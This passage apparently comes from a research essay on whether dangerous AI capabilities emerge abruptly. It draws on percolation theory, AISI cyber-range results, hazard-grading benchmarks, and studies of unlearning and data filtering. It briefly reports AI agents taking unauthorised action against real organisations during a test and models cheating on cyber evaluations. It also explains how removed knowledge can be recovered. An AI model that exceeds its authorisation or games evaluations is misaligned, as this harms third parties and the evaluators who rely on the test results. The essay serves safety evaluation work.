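When each rule needs two ingredients, the share of items that can be reached jumps from 21% to 93% when 9.8% of the items are available at the start. Just below that point, many rules are missing only one ingredient. Each new item supplies the missing ingredient for some of these rules, and their products do the same for others, but the process dies out. Just above that point, it continues until nearly everything is reached. An evaluator who counted only the starting items would see a rise from 9% to 10%.

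Moore and colleagues prove that rules with two ingredients each cause a jump in the share of items within reach only if, on average, more than two rules can produce each item. With fewer rules, that share grows continuously.

Real tasks would probably mix simple links with more demanding ones. *Continuous and discontinuous phase transitions in hypergraph processes* studies networks in which some links join two points and others join three. A three-point link makes its last point reachable once the other two are. The reachable share grows gradually past the threshold if three-point links are less than a third as common as two-point links, and jumps if they are more common than that. With equal numbers of both, the paper's equations give a jump from almost nothing to about 86% of all points.

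Different starting points make the jump at different times. Just past the threshold, most starting points still lead almost nowhere, while a few lead to 86% of the network. The share of starting points that reach most of the network then grows continuously from zero. A benchmark that averaged over many starting points could therefore show a smooth curve, even though each one went from reaching almost nothing to most of the network in one step.

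### The 3-core

The standard example of a jump in an ordinary random graph is the 3-core, the group of points left after repeatedly removing every point with fewer than three links. Each round of removal takes links away from the remaining points, which may leave some of them with fewer than three. The process stops when every remaining point has at least three links to the others.

In 1996, Pittel, Spencer and Wormald, in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph*, proved that it jumps from almost nothing to about 27% of all points at mean degree 3.35. The reason is visible in an equation for q, the chance that a neighbour of a surviving point also survives. The neighbour already has one link to a survivor, so it needs at least two more. At mean degree c, this gives

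q = 1 − (1 + cq) exp(−cq).

Below 3.35, the only solution is q = 0. At 3.35, another solution appears at about q = 0.54, far from zero, so the 3-core is large as soon as it appears.

Stricter requirements delay the jump and make it larger. The 4-core appears at mean degree 5.14 and immediately contains 43% of the points, while the 5-core appears at 6.81 with 55%. The 2-core grows from zero along with the giant component, without a jump.

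By the time the 3-core appears, the giant component already contains about 96% of all points, so a test of whether points are connected would show almost no change at that moment.

### No one has seen this in a model

No study seems to have shown that a language model's knowledge makes a jump of this kind. The jumps described here come from theorems about very large random networks, and nobody has measured which of a model's facts or skills work only in combination, or how many each combination needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the network behind a capability as one of ordinary links between pairs. In their theory, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues assume that a model acquires a skill only after learning a minimum number of the skill's concepts.

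The studies of add-ons come closer, because researchers can read what each add-on does. But they didn't test whether many harmful combinations appear together as an agent gains add-ons. A jump also requires the product of one combination to be an ingredient in others, as the bookings are in Spera's travel example. *When Safe Skills Collide* counts each forbidden combination as a harm in itself, so completing one doesn't bring the agent closer to completing another.

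## Testing for dangerous abilities that need many steps

The main way to find out whether a model can carry out a long harmful task is to give it one and watch, because evaluators can't look up a model's own abilities in a file as they can with an add-on. Some of the best evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an AI agent tries to break into. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models on the same range, and its results for 2026 show how far the agents got and how often they finished.

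### A 32-step attack

AISI calls the range The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and the test doesn't penalize the agent for setting off alarms.

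No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, the best US models were completing it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release, completed it in 1 of 10.

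The table adds the average number of steps (for GPT-5.5, The Decoder puts it at around 22).

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Complete attacks expected if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Best US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 | 8.0 |

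From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by just over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to three in ten. Someone who tracked only complete attacks would have had no warning, whereas tracking steps would have shown that Opus 4.6, released in February, was already getting halfway about two months before Mythos Preview finished.

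The last column assumes that an attack ends at the first failed step and that every step has the same success rate p. The average number of steps completed is then p + p² + ... + p³², and the share of complete attacks is p³². An average of 16 steps implies that p is about 0.953, which gives 2.2 complete attacks in ten. With only ten attempts per model, no single gap is strong evidence, but every model completed fewer attacks than this calculation predicts. The later steps are probably harder, or problems build up during an attack.

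Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten attempts, and its three complete attacks account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise in the average came from attempts that got past the point where others stalled and then completed the attack. The average is therefore a weaker early warning than it looks, because it partly reflects the completion rate. A list of where each attempt stopped would be more useful.

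### What tests of single skills miss

AISI also gives models narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two models differed more on the range than these scores suggest, because GPT-5.4 never completed the attack.

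By May, the narrow tasks were too easy to rank the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview every time solved all six of the tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Perfect scores on narrow tasks did not guarantee success on the whole task, since a newer version of the model still failed The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts in the same round of tests.

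On narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But on the range it stopped at about step 11, level only with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that GLM-5.2 had kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. We can't tell which from the number of steps completed.

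Other tests found a similar weakness. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage of a simulated attack but never a whole one. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but then fail to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, though they would surely overestimate it for a model that can't yet combine its skills. The danger is that the model learns to combine those skills later, when its scores on single tasks have little room left to rise.

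Component tests can also make a model look too weak. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, presumably because a weakly defended network offers easier ways in. A developer who had assumed that turning flaws into severe attacks was the essential skill and taken the score of zero as proof of safety would have been wrong.

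A better use of component tests is to look for bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and a model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them but only 2% of the time on the other. It will complete about 1% of attacks. If its success rate at the weak stage rises to 95%, it will complete 60%. Evaluators can check for a bottleneck by starting some attempts just after the point where the model usually stalls. If it then completes the remaining stages, improvement at that one point could produce a sudden jump in its overall success rate.

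### How the budget creates a threshold

The result also depends on how much text the agent may read and write before the evaluator stops it. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for any model, including those that later finished 7 attempts in 10.

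AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If one model needs 12 million tokens for an attack and its successor needs 9 million, the first will fail and the second will succeed under a limit of 10 million.

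On AISI's narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, with no sharp change. But under a safety policy that treats a 20% success rate as dangerous, the model would pass with 2 million tokens and fail with 50 million.

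Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI measures the length, in human working time, of the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also around 60% steeper at the larger budget. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the budget the evaluator chooses.

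More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suspects that agents gain most where they can check their own work, as they can with code, and less where feedback is slow or unreliable. If so, the results for cyberattacks may not apply to laboratory biology, where it can take days to find out that an experiment has failed.

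### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones has one intended sequence of steps, so it can't reveal a connectivity threshold, which depends on having many alternative routes. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is closer to a suitable test because it has stronger security and no planted route, so the agent has to find its own.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts because a technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

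Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives reasons for caution. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, the change from never succeeding to always succeeding between releases was extremely abrupt.

It could have several causes. Astra's knowledge of computer systems may have grown enough to connect. But Astra also improved at puzzles that need hardly any knowledge, and a modest gain in reliability at each step could have had the same effect on a long attack. A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close Sol came to passing.

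Records of what the agents tried could help distinguish these explanations. If connectivity was the cause, Sol should have run out of ways forward from most starting points, while Astra should have found many different routes. If reliability was the cause, Sol should have found mostly the same routes as Astra but made mistakes along the way. Even with these records, one range and three models from the same company are too few to settle the question.

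### Grading answers in biology and chemistry

Evaluators can't safely let a model complete a whole harmful task in biology or chemistry, so they mostly grade what it writes. The *SciHazard* benchmark checks whether a model has assembled public information into something more dangerous. It has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, and 600 harmless questions that use the same alarming vocabulary, to catch models that refuse too much. Many of the hazardous questions start from one of 1,548 substances on official control lists.

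Each answer gets two ratings from 1 to 4. Executability (E) is how well someone could act on the answer, and net-new risk (N) is how much it adds to what is already public. The severity of the question (H) runs from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. The score is

H × R × (E + N) / 8.

To rate executability (E), a language model lists ten requirements for a workable answer and marks some as essential. An answer that misses an essential requirement starts with a low rating, even if everything else in it is right, though a second language model can overrule this. The rating therefore reflects how one missing step can ruin a procedure. The final score reflects this less, because it adds E and N instead of multiplying them. An answer that nobody could use (E = 1) but that adds a great deal to public knowledge (N = 4) still gets five-eighths of the maximum.

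The researchers tested 31 systems. Deep research agents, which search for and read many sources before they answer, scored 32.3% higher on average than ordinary language models. They could be better at assembling scattered facts, since they can look up missing information. But they also refused far less often, and a refusal scores zero, so the average doesn't show how much of the difference comes from ability. If refusals fell from 40% to about 20%, for example, the average would rise by a third without any change in the answers.

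The experts agreed more when they rated executability and net-new risk separately than when they gave a single rating for overall harm. Three doctoral candidates graded answers to 173 questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.81 for executability, 0.77 for net-new risk, and 0.57 for overall harm.

However, testing one part can't replace testing the others. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on what they knew about hazardous chemistry and biology, how well they resisted persistent requests, and how usable their answers were once they gave in. The three scores were only weakly to moderately related. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted, and when the most resistant models gave in, their answers were no less usable than those of other models.

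Good written answers also don't guarantee results in the laboratory. AISI reported in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But such help is useful to a novice only if the novice understands it, has the equipment and has the manual skill to do the work.

The direct way to measure this is a trial in which some novices use an AI model and others have only the internet. Such trials face the same problem of steep curves as the cyber ranges. Suppose the work has five stages, and the model raises a novice's chance of success at each stage from 55% to 65%. The share who complete all five then rises from 5% to about 12%. A trial that counted only complete successes would need around 275 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone attempted every stage and the results were independent,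 a trial that counted each stage separately would need only about 75 per group. A small trial that finds no effect on the whole procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

### When people supply the missing step

Even if abilities improve steadily, their use can change abruptly. The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* made this argument about people handing work to coding agents. An attacker faces a similar choice, which depends on the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes).

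The cyber ranges give a rough idea of where this threshold might lie. A long attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a human expert charged $100 an hour, 20 hours of work would cost $2,000. The model would then be cheaper per success if it succeeded in more than about 4% of attempts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent further tries, so attackers would need a higher success rate.

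Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has responded to such arguments by saying that people fill the gaps in what AI can do. A model that can complete 28 of 32 steps is useless on its own but valuable to someone who can do the other four. As models improve, the missing steps become fewer and easier, so more people can do them. Harm should then grow gradually, and society should see smaller incidents before larger ones.

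The same applies to gaps filled by another model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Tests in which a single model starts from nothing would miss this.

Ngo's reply is convincing for the first harmful uses but less so for their number. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours of work, and a person does whatever the model can't. If the model does half the work, each attack takes the person 10 hours. If it does 90%, each attack takes 2 hours, and at 99% it takes 12 minutes. The number of attacks one person can carry out in a given time rises to 2, 10 and then 100 times the original. When the model can do everything, human time no longer limits the number. Most of the increase comes as the model takes over the last tenth of the work, even though people were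 filling the gaps throughout.

Gap-filling also requires someone who has the missing skill and is willing to use it, and few people may be able to supply a rare laboratory technique. It does little to smooth the risk from AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, since the operators wouldn't knowingly help. AISI has already encountered this risk during a routine cyber test, when it found that its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

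Testing a person and a model together therefore matters as much as testing the model alone. An evaluator could let a novice, and then an expert, help the model for a fixed number of minutes and record how much further the attack gets. If ten minutes of help turns a failure into a success, the model's score of zero on its own is weak evidence that it is safe.

### How often to test, and with what margin

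Ten attempts are too few to rule out a rare success. In the example above, the model would become cheaper than the expert if it succeeded 4% of the time. A model with that success rate has about a two-in-three chance of failing ten times in a row. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 4%, an evaluator would need to see about 75 attempts all fail. At $85 each, those attempts would cost around $6,400, very little compared with the cost of developing a large model.

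Evaluators also need to know when to test again. Training compute is a poor guide to ability, which is a weakness of retesting whenever a company trains a model with more computing power than before. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, so a rule that required tests only above that level would have missed them. Outside estimates of their compute were typically too high. Training compute also leaves out the tokens an agent spends on the task itself, which determined whether agents succeeded on The Last Ones.

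Testing only when a new model is released can also miss jumps in ability. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the later version also completed a second range, an industrial system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new model release. Developers should therefore test again after significant further training, and probably also when they give a model new tools or a much larger budget.

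The rate of progress gives a rough minimum for the safety margin. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. At the faster rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.4 between tests six months apart. The larger token budget increased task length by a factor of about 7, so the combined factor is about 17. To be reasonably sure that a model couldn't complete a 20-hour attack before the next test, an evaluator using the smaller budget would need to find that it could only complete tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

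This is only a rule of thumb. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded even the faster trend, which is a reason to use a wider margin. But the estimates come from narrow tasks, and the ranges have so far been harder than narrow tasks of similar length. Almost any margin based on complete attacks alone would have been too small to anticipate the sudden success on Zero Energy. Both models had already passed the test when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, a response reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

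A margin based on partial progress would give more warning. A developer could decide in advance to add safeguards once a model completes half the steps on average, or once any single attempt gets past the stage where earlier models stalled. On The Last Ones, the first rule would have applied to Opus 4.6, before any model had completed the attack. Such a margin might sometimes lead to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but that seems acceptable for models that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw them or restore their safeguards afterwards. Kimi K3 completed the attack only about three months after Mythos Preview first did.

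Evaluators also have to check how a model passed a test. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating may make a model look more capable than it is if it exploits a flaw in the test, or less capable if it gets caught and scores zero. Reading the records of each attempt is slow, but it also shows evaluators where the model stalled and what it would have needed to continue.

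## Removing hazardous facts, or never teaching them

Developers who expect a model to gain a dangerous ability can try to remove the knowledge behind it after training (unlearning) or leave that knowledge out of the training text (data filtering). Both matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If abilities appear when a model's knowledge passes a connectivity threshold, removing enough of that knowledge to fall back below the threshold should make them disappear.

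### The threshold in reverse

Deleting a random share q of a network's links lowers its mean degree from c to c(1 − q). The giant component disappears when the mean degree falls to 1, so the share that must be deleted is 1 − 1/c. This share grows with the network's density, from a third of the links at mean degree 1.5 to 80% at mean degree 5 and 95% at mean degree 20.

The table starts from a mean degree of 5.

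| Share of links deleted | Mean degree left | Points in the giant component | Pairs joined by some path | Particular two-link chains still intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 40% | 3 | 94% | 88% | 36% |
| 60% | 2 | 80% | 63% | 16% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| 80% | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Removing 60% of the links would leave 63% of all pairs still connected by some route. But an evaluator with a fixed list of two-hop questions would find 84% of the chains behind those questions broken, and could easily conclude that the removal had worked.

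Those routes are longer, though. In a network of a million points, when the mean degree falls from 5 to 2, the typical path grows from about 9 links to about 20. A model that could follow at most nine links would go from reaching most of the network to reaching about 1,000 points, so removing facts starts to work on such a model long before the network reaches the threshold.

### Hubs and single targets

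Random deletion is the least efficient way to break up a network that has hubs. Henry and colleagues give the general formula for the share of links that must survive to keep a giant component:

⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩),

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per point and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. A few hubs make ⟨k²⟩ very large. Suppose 99% of points have two links and 1% have 100. The formula gives 3%, so random deletion would have to remove 97% of the links. Deleting only the hubs removes about 56% of the links, and that is enough to destroy the giant component. (If the ordinary points had three links each, it would survive even that.)

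Losing hubs also reduces a model's usefulness more than losing other points, because answering thousands of harmless questions requires facts about countries, common chemicals and standard laboratory techniques.

A developer may only want to put one dangerous result out of reach. In a million-point network with mean degree 5, breaking up the giant component takes about 2 million deletions, but isolating a single point takes about five. The difficulty is finding all five. Suppose the developer finds and deletes each of the target's links with probability r and leaves the rest of the network alone. The chance that the target is still attached to the giant component is

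1 − exp(−c(1 − r)g),

where g is the giant component's share of all points. At mean degree 5, this is 63% if r is 80%, 22% if r is 95%, and 5% if r is 99%.

This chance falls smoothly, with no threshold. So an experiment that removes single facts and checks whether the model can still reach them couldn't reveal a connectivity threshold, even if the model's knowledge were a perfect random graph.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test of scientific ability in which researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with all the knowledge that directly supports it, and see whether the model could derive the result again from what was left. Success would count as discovery in that test, but if a developer had removed a hazardous result, it would mean that the developer had missed a way to derive it.

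### Forgetting a fact but not what follows from it

If a model forgets who runs Tesla, it should no longer be able to say where Tesla's chief executive was born. Choi, Park and colleagues tested this in *Breaking Chains* (2024), using about 520 facts and the multi-hop questions that depended on them. They counted a model as knowing an answer if that answer was its top prediction.

The table shows results for negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that trains the model to make the answers selected for removal less likely. The model is also trained on facts it should keep. The last column shows the score we would expect if answering each multi-hop question required its removed fact.

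| Model | Removed facts, before and after | Multi-hop questions, before and after | Multi-hop score expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% → 66.8% | 98.1% → 90.0% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 89.1% → 36.6% | 81.4% → 88.5% | 33% |

Phi got better at questions about facts it had supposedly lost. The extra training probably explains the increase, because Phi's score on multi-hop questions about facts it was meant to keep also rose, from 81.5% to 90.2%.

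These scores don't prove that the models reached the answer through another chain of facts. One question was which continent contains the home country of Castres Olympique, a French sports team. Before any unlearning, Llama placed the team in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe". It may have used one of the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude, such as associating the team's name with the continent.

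Stronger unlearning removed the multi-hop answers, but it also removed most of the facts the model was meant to keep. Without the extra training, Llama's score on the chosen facts fell to 11.0%, and its score on the facts to be kept fell from 98.9% to 14.1%.

Choi and colleagues then tried having the system refuse to answer instead of making the model forget. Their system splits a multi-hop question into single steps, answers them with the original model, and declines to reply if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any of those answers. This cut Llama's multi-hop score from 90.0% to 7.4%, but its score on questions it should still answer also fell, from 95.4% to 86.2%. The method would not protect an open-weight model, since anyone who downloaded the model could remove the check. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge is still in the model.

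They also ask how many hops a developer should remove, since all knowledge might be connected. At mean degree 5, about 155 points lie within three links of a given fact's starting point, and about 3,900 within five. *GONE* (2026), a later benchmark that represents facts as a graph, tests two conflicting goals. It checks whether a removed fact can still be recovered through multi-hop chains, but it also requires the model to keep unrelated facts in the same neighbourhood.

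### Removed facts that come back

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to six unlearning methods, three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) and six kinds of multi-hop question. Some questions required the model to follow a chain of facts, while others required it to eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from a false consequence.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question. Subtracting the weight changes associated with the chosen facts reduced Llama's accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 64% on multi-hop chains, but by only 28% on questions that required backward reasoning. Multi-hop questions didn't always recover more of the removed facts than direct questions did. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the chosen facts, reduced Llama's accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 83% on chains.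 A few methods improved models' accuracy on some kinds of question about the removed facts.

Qian and colleagues tried three recovery methods on questions that unlearning had made the models fail. None of the methods supplied the missing facts. Across the six unlearning methods and three models, this gave 54 comparisons between direct and multi-hop questions. Multi-hop questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of them, direct questions in 12, and two were ties. After gradient ascent, one recovery method restored 56% of Llama's multi-hop answers and 42% of its direct ones. After an unlearning method that shifts the model's attention away from key words, Llama recovered 60% of multi-hop answers and 79% of direct ones.

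The average gap over all 54 comparisons is only about 4 percentage points in favour of multi-hop questions, and it may exist partly because a model's answers to harder questions are less stable to begin with. The recovery of direct answers matters more, because a model that can answer again without being given new information must have retained the fact.

These methods seem mostly to make links unusable while leaving them stored. If so, the arithmetic of removal holds only while the links stay unusable. Anything that made many of these links usable again at once could bring back a giant component without teaching the model any new facts.

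None of the six methods could remove facts thoroughly, make them hard to recover and leave the model's general abilities intact at once. On a set of real-world facts, the most thorough method cut Llama's accuracy by 93%, but it also halved the model's score on a broad reasoning test. Language models wrote and graded the questions, so some differences between question types may come from how they were built.

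Deleted links can also return through their neighbours. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. They represent each entity as a list of numbers and use these to predict which entities are linked. After a deletion, ordinary further training on the remaining links restored deleted facts through the entities that the deleted and remaining links shared. It restored more of them than a model retrained without those facts would recover. This is good evidence that a link's neighbours can help restore it, but the recovery doesn't involve following a path from one fact to another, and the result may not carry over to language models.

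### Leaving the material out of training

A model that never learned a fact has nothing to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from the final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, and dropped 5.0% of that stage's documents.

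The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers to questions about hazardous biology one at a time. They kept some ability on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because such questions contain clues. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back in. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Extra training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous material, but didn't affect the filtered models.

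The 300 million tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of high-quality hazardous text to hold an attacker back more than the cost of computing. Their set of documents and questions, which is only a stand-in for dangerous material, cost its makers over $200,000 to create.

Two later studies found the same ranking, using medicine as a harmless substitute. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. To regain normal performance on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as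 many training tokens as an unlearned model of the same size, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how precise the filter is.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression by repeatedly pushing the model away from medical knowledge while training it on filtered text. At 1 billion parameters, reaching an unfiltered model's performance on medical text then took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone. Someone with enough text could presumably still teach the model medical knowledge.

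These studies leave open whether filtering also prevents the multi-hop leaks that occur after unlearning. Choi and Qian and their colleagues removed scattered facts and left the surrounding ones in place. The filters removed most of a topic along with the facts around it, which comes closer to removing every route by which a model could infer the missing facts, but the researchers tested the filtered models with direct questions and by measuring how well they predicted text. Nobody seems to have given filtered and unlearned models the same multi-hop test.

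### With the missing page in the prompt

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Filtered models did well once the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of them held up when a model was given both extra training and the missing passage.

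Each abstract contained the whole answer, so this reading test showed only that filtering had left the models' general ability to understand biology text intact. It didn't test whether a filtered model, given one missing fact, could complete a ten-step chain in a field it knows almost nothing about. According to the theory of lookups, completing such a chain would take far more searches below the threshold than above it.

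O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the passage directly, so the model might add little. This argument is convincing for a single passage but weaker when the answer is spread over many documents, because most of the work is then assembling it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with others for this reason.

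### How much can slip through?

Filtering is less effective at breaking up a network of facts when each fact recurs across documents. Suppose each fact appears in ten documents, and a model can learn it from any one of them. A filter that randomly drops 60% of the documents removes only 0.6% of the facts (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Bringing a network from mean degree 5 down to the threshold requires removing 80% of the facts, and the filter would have to drop 98% of the documents to do that.

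The assumption about a single mention is too pessimistic for small models. Rathi and Radford's best filter disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, yet the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. But the assumption may become more realistic as models improve. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

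They also randomly flipped some of the filter's labels to measure the effect of errors. The first errors weakened the filter most, and further errors made less and less difference. If knowledge had to pass a threshold before it was useful, the first few errors should instead have done little harm, because the leaked material would have remained in small, disconnected clusters.

This is the closest thing to a removal curve in any of these studies. It shows no threshold but doesn't rule one out, because the error rate never fell below 11% and a threshold could lie lower. Rathi and Radford also measured how well the models predicted medical text, which can improve smoothly even if the ability to combine facts appears abruptly.

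Filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but the researchers who trained them warn that this could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that get through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. The filter would then suddenly become less effective because the model was better at learning, even though the leaked data was the same. Liao and colleagues' theory of learning cascades contains a jump of this kind.

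### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A filter that removed every explicit statement of a hazardous fact would still leave hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct a fact that no document states. They gave five cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and did not identify the cities anywhere in the training data. They then trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction from each one to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

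The model named the correct city 56% of the time when asked afterwards, without chain of thought or any of the distances in the prompt. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick the food eaten there from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. Answering correctly takes two steps, from the code name to the country and from the country to its food.

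In another task, models had to infer the bias of a coin from the results of single flips. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from over a hundred separate examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

The ability was limited. Models that had inferred two unnamed mathematical functions could barely combine them, beating the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function after the other and by 20 when adding or subtracting them. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. They thought models of that time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, where the hidden facts would be more complex and the hints buried in unrelated text. Their training data also made the task easier by attaching a consistent label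 to each hidden city. The models they tested are now old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so these limits may not hold today.

Each distance in the city experiment helps locate the same unknown city, whereas a chain of facts breaks if one link is missing, so the experiment is not an example of percolation. Three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on a globe. The model saw about 5,000 statements per city, so a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave about 50, more than enough for a person with a map to find the city. A model may need some minimum number, but Treutlein and colleagues didn't look for it, and it would be a threshold in the amount of evidence, not in connectivity.

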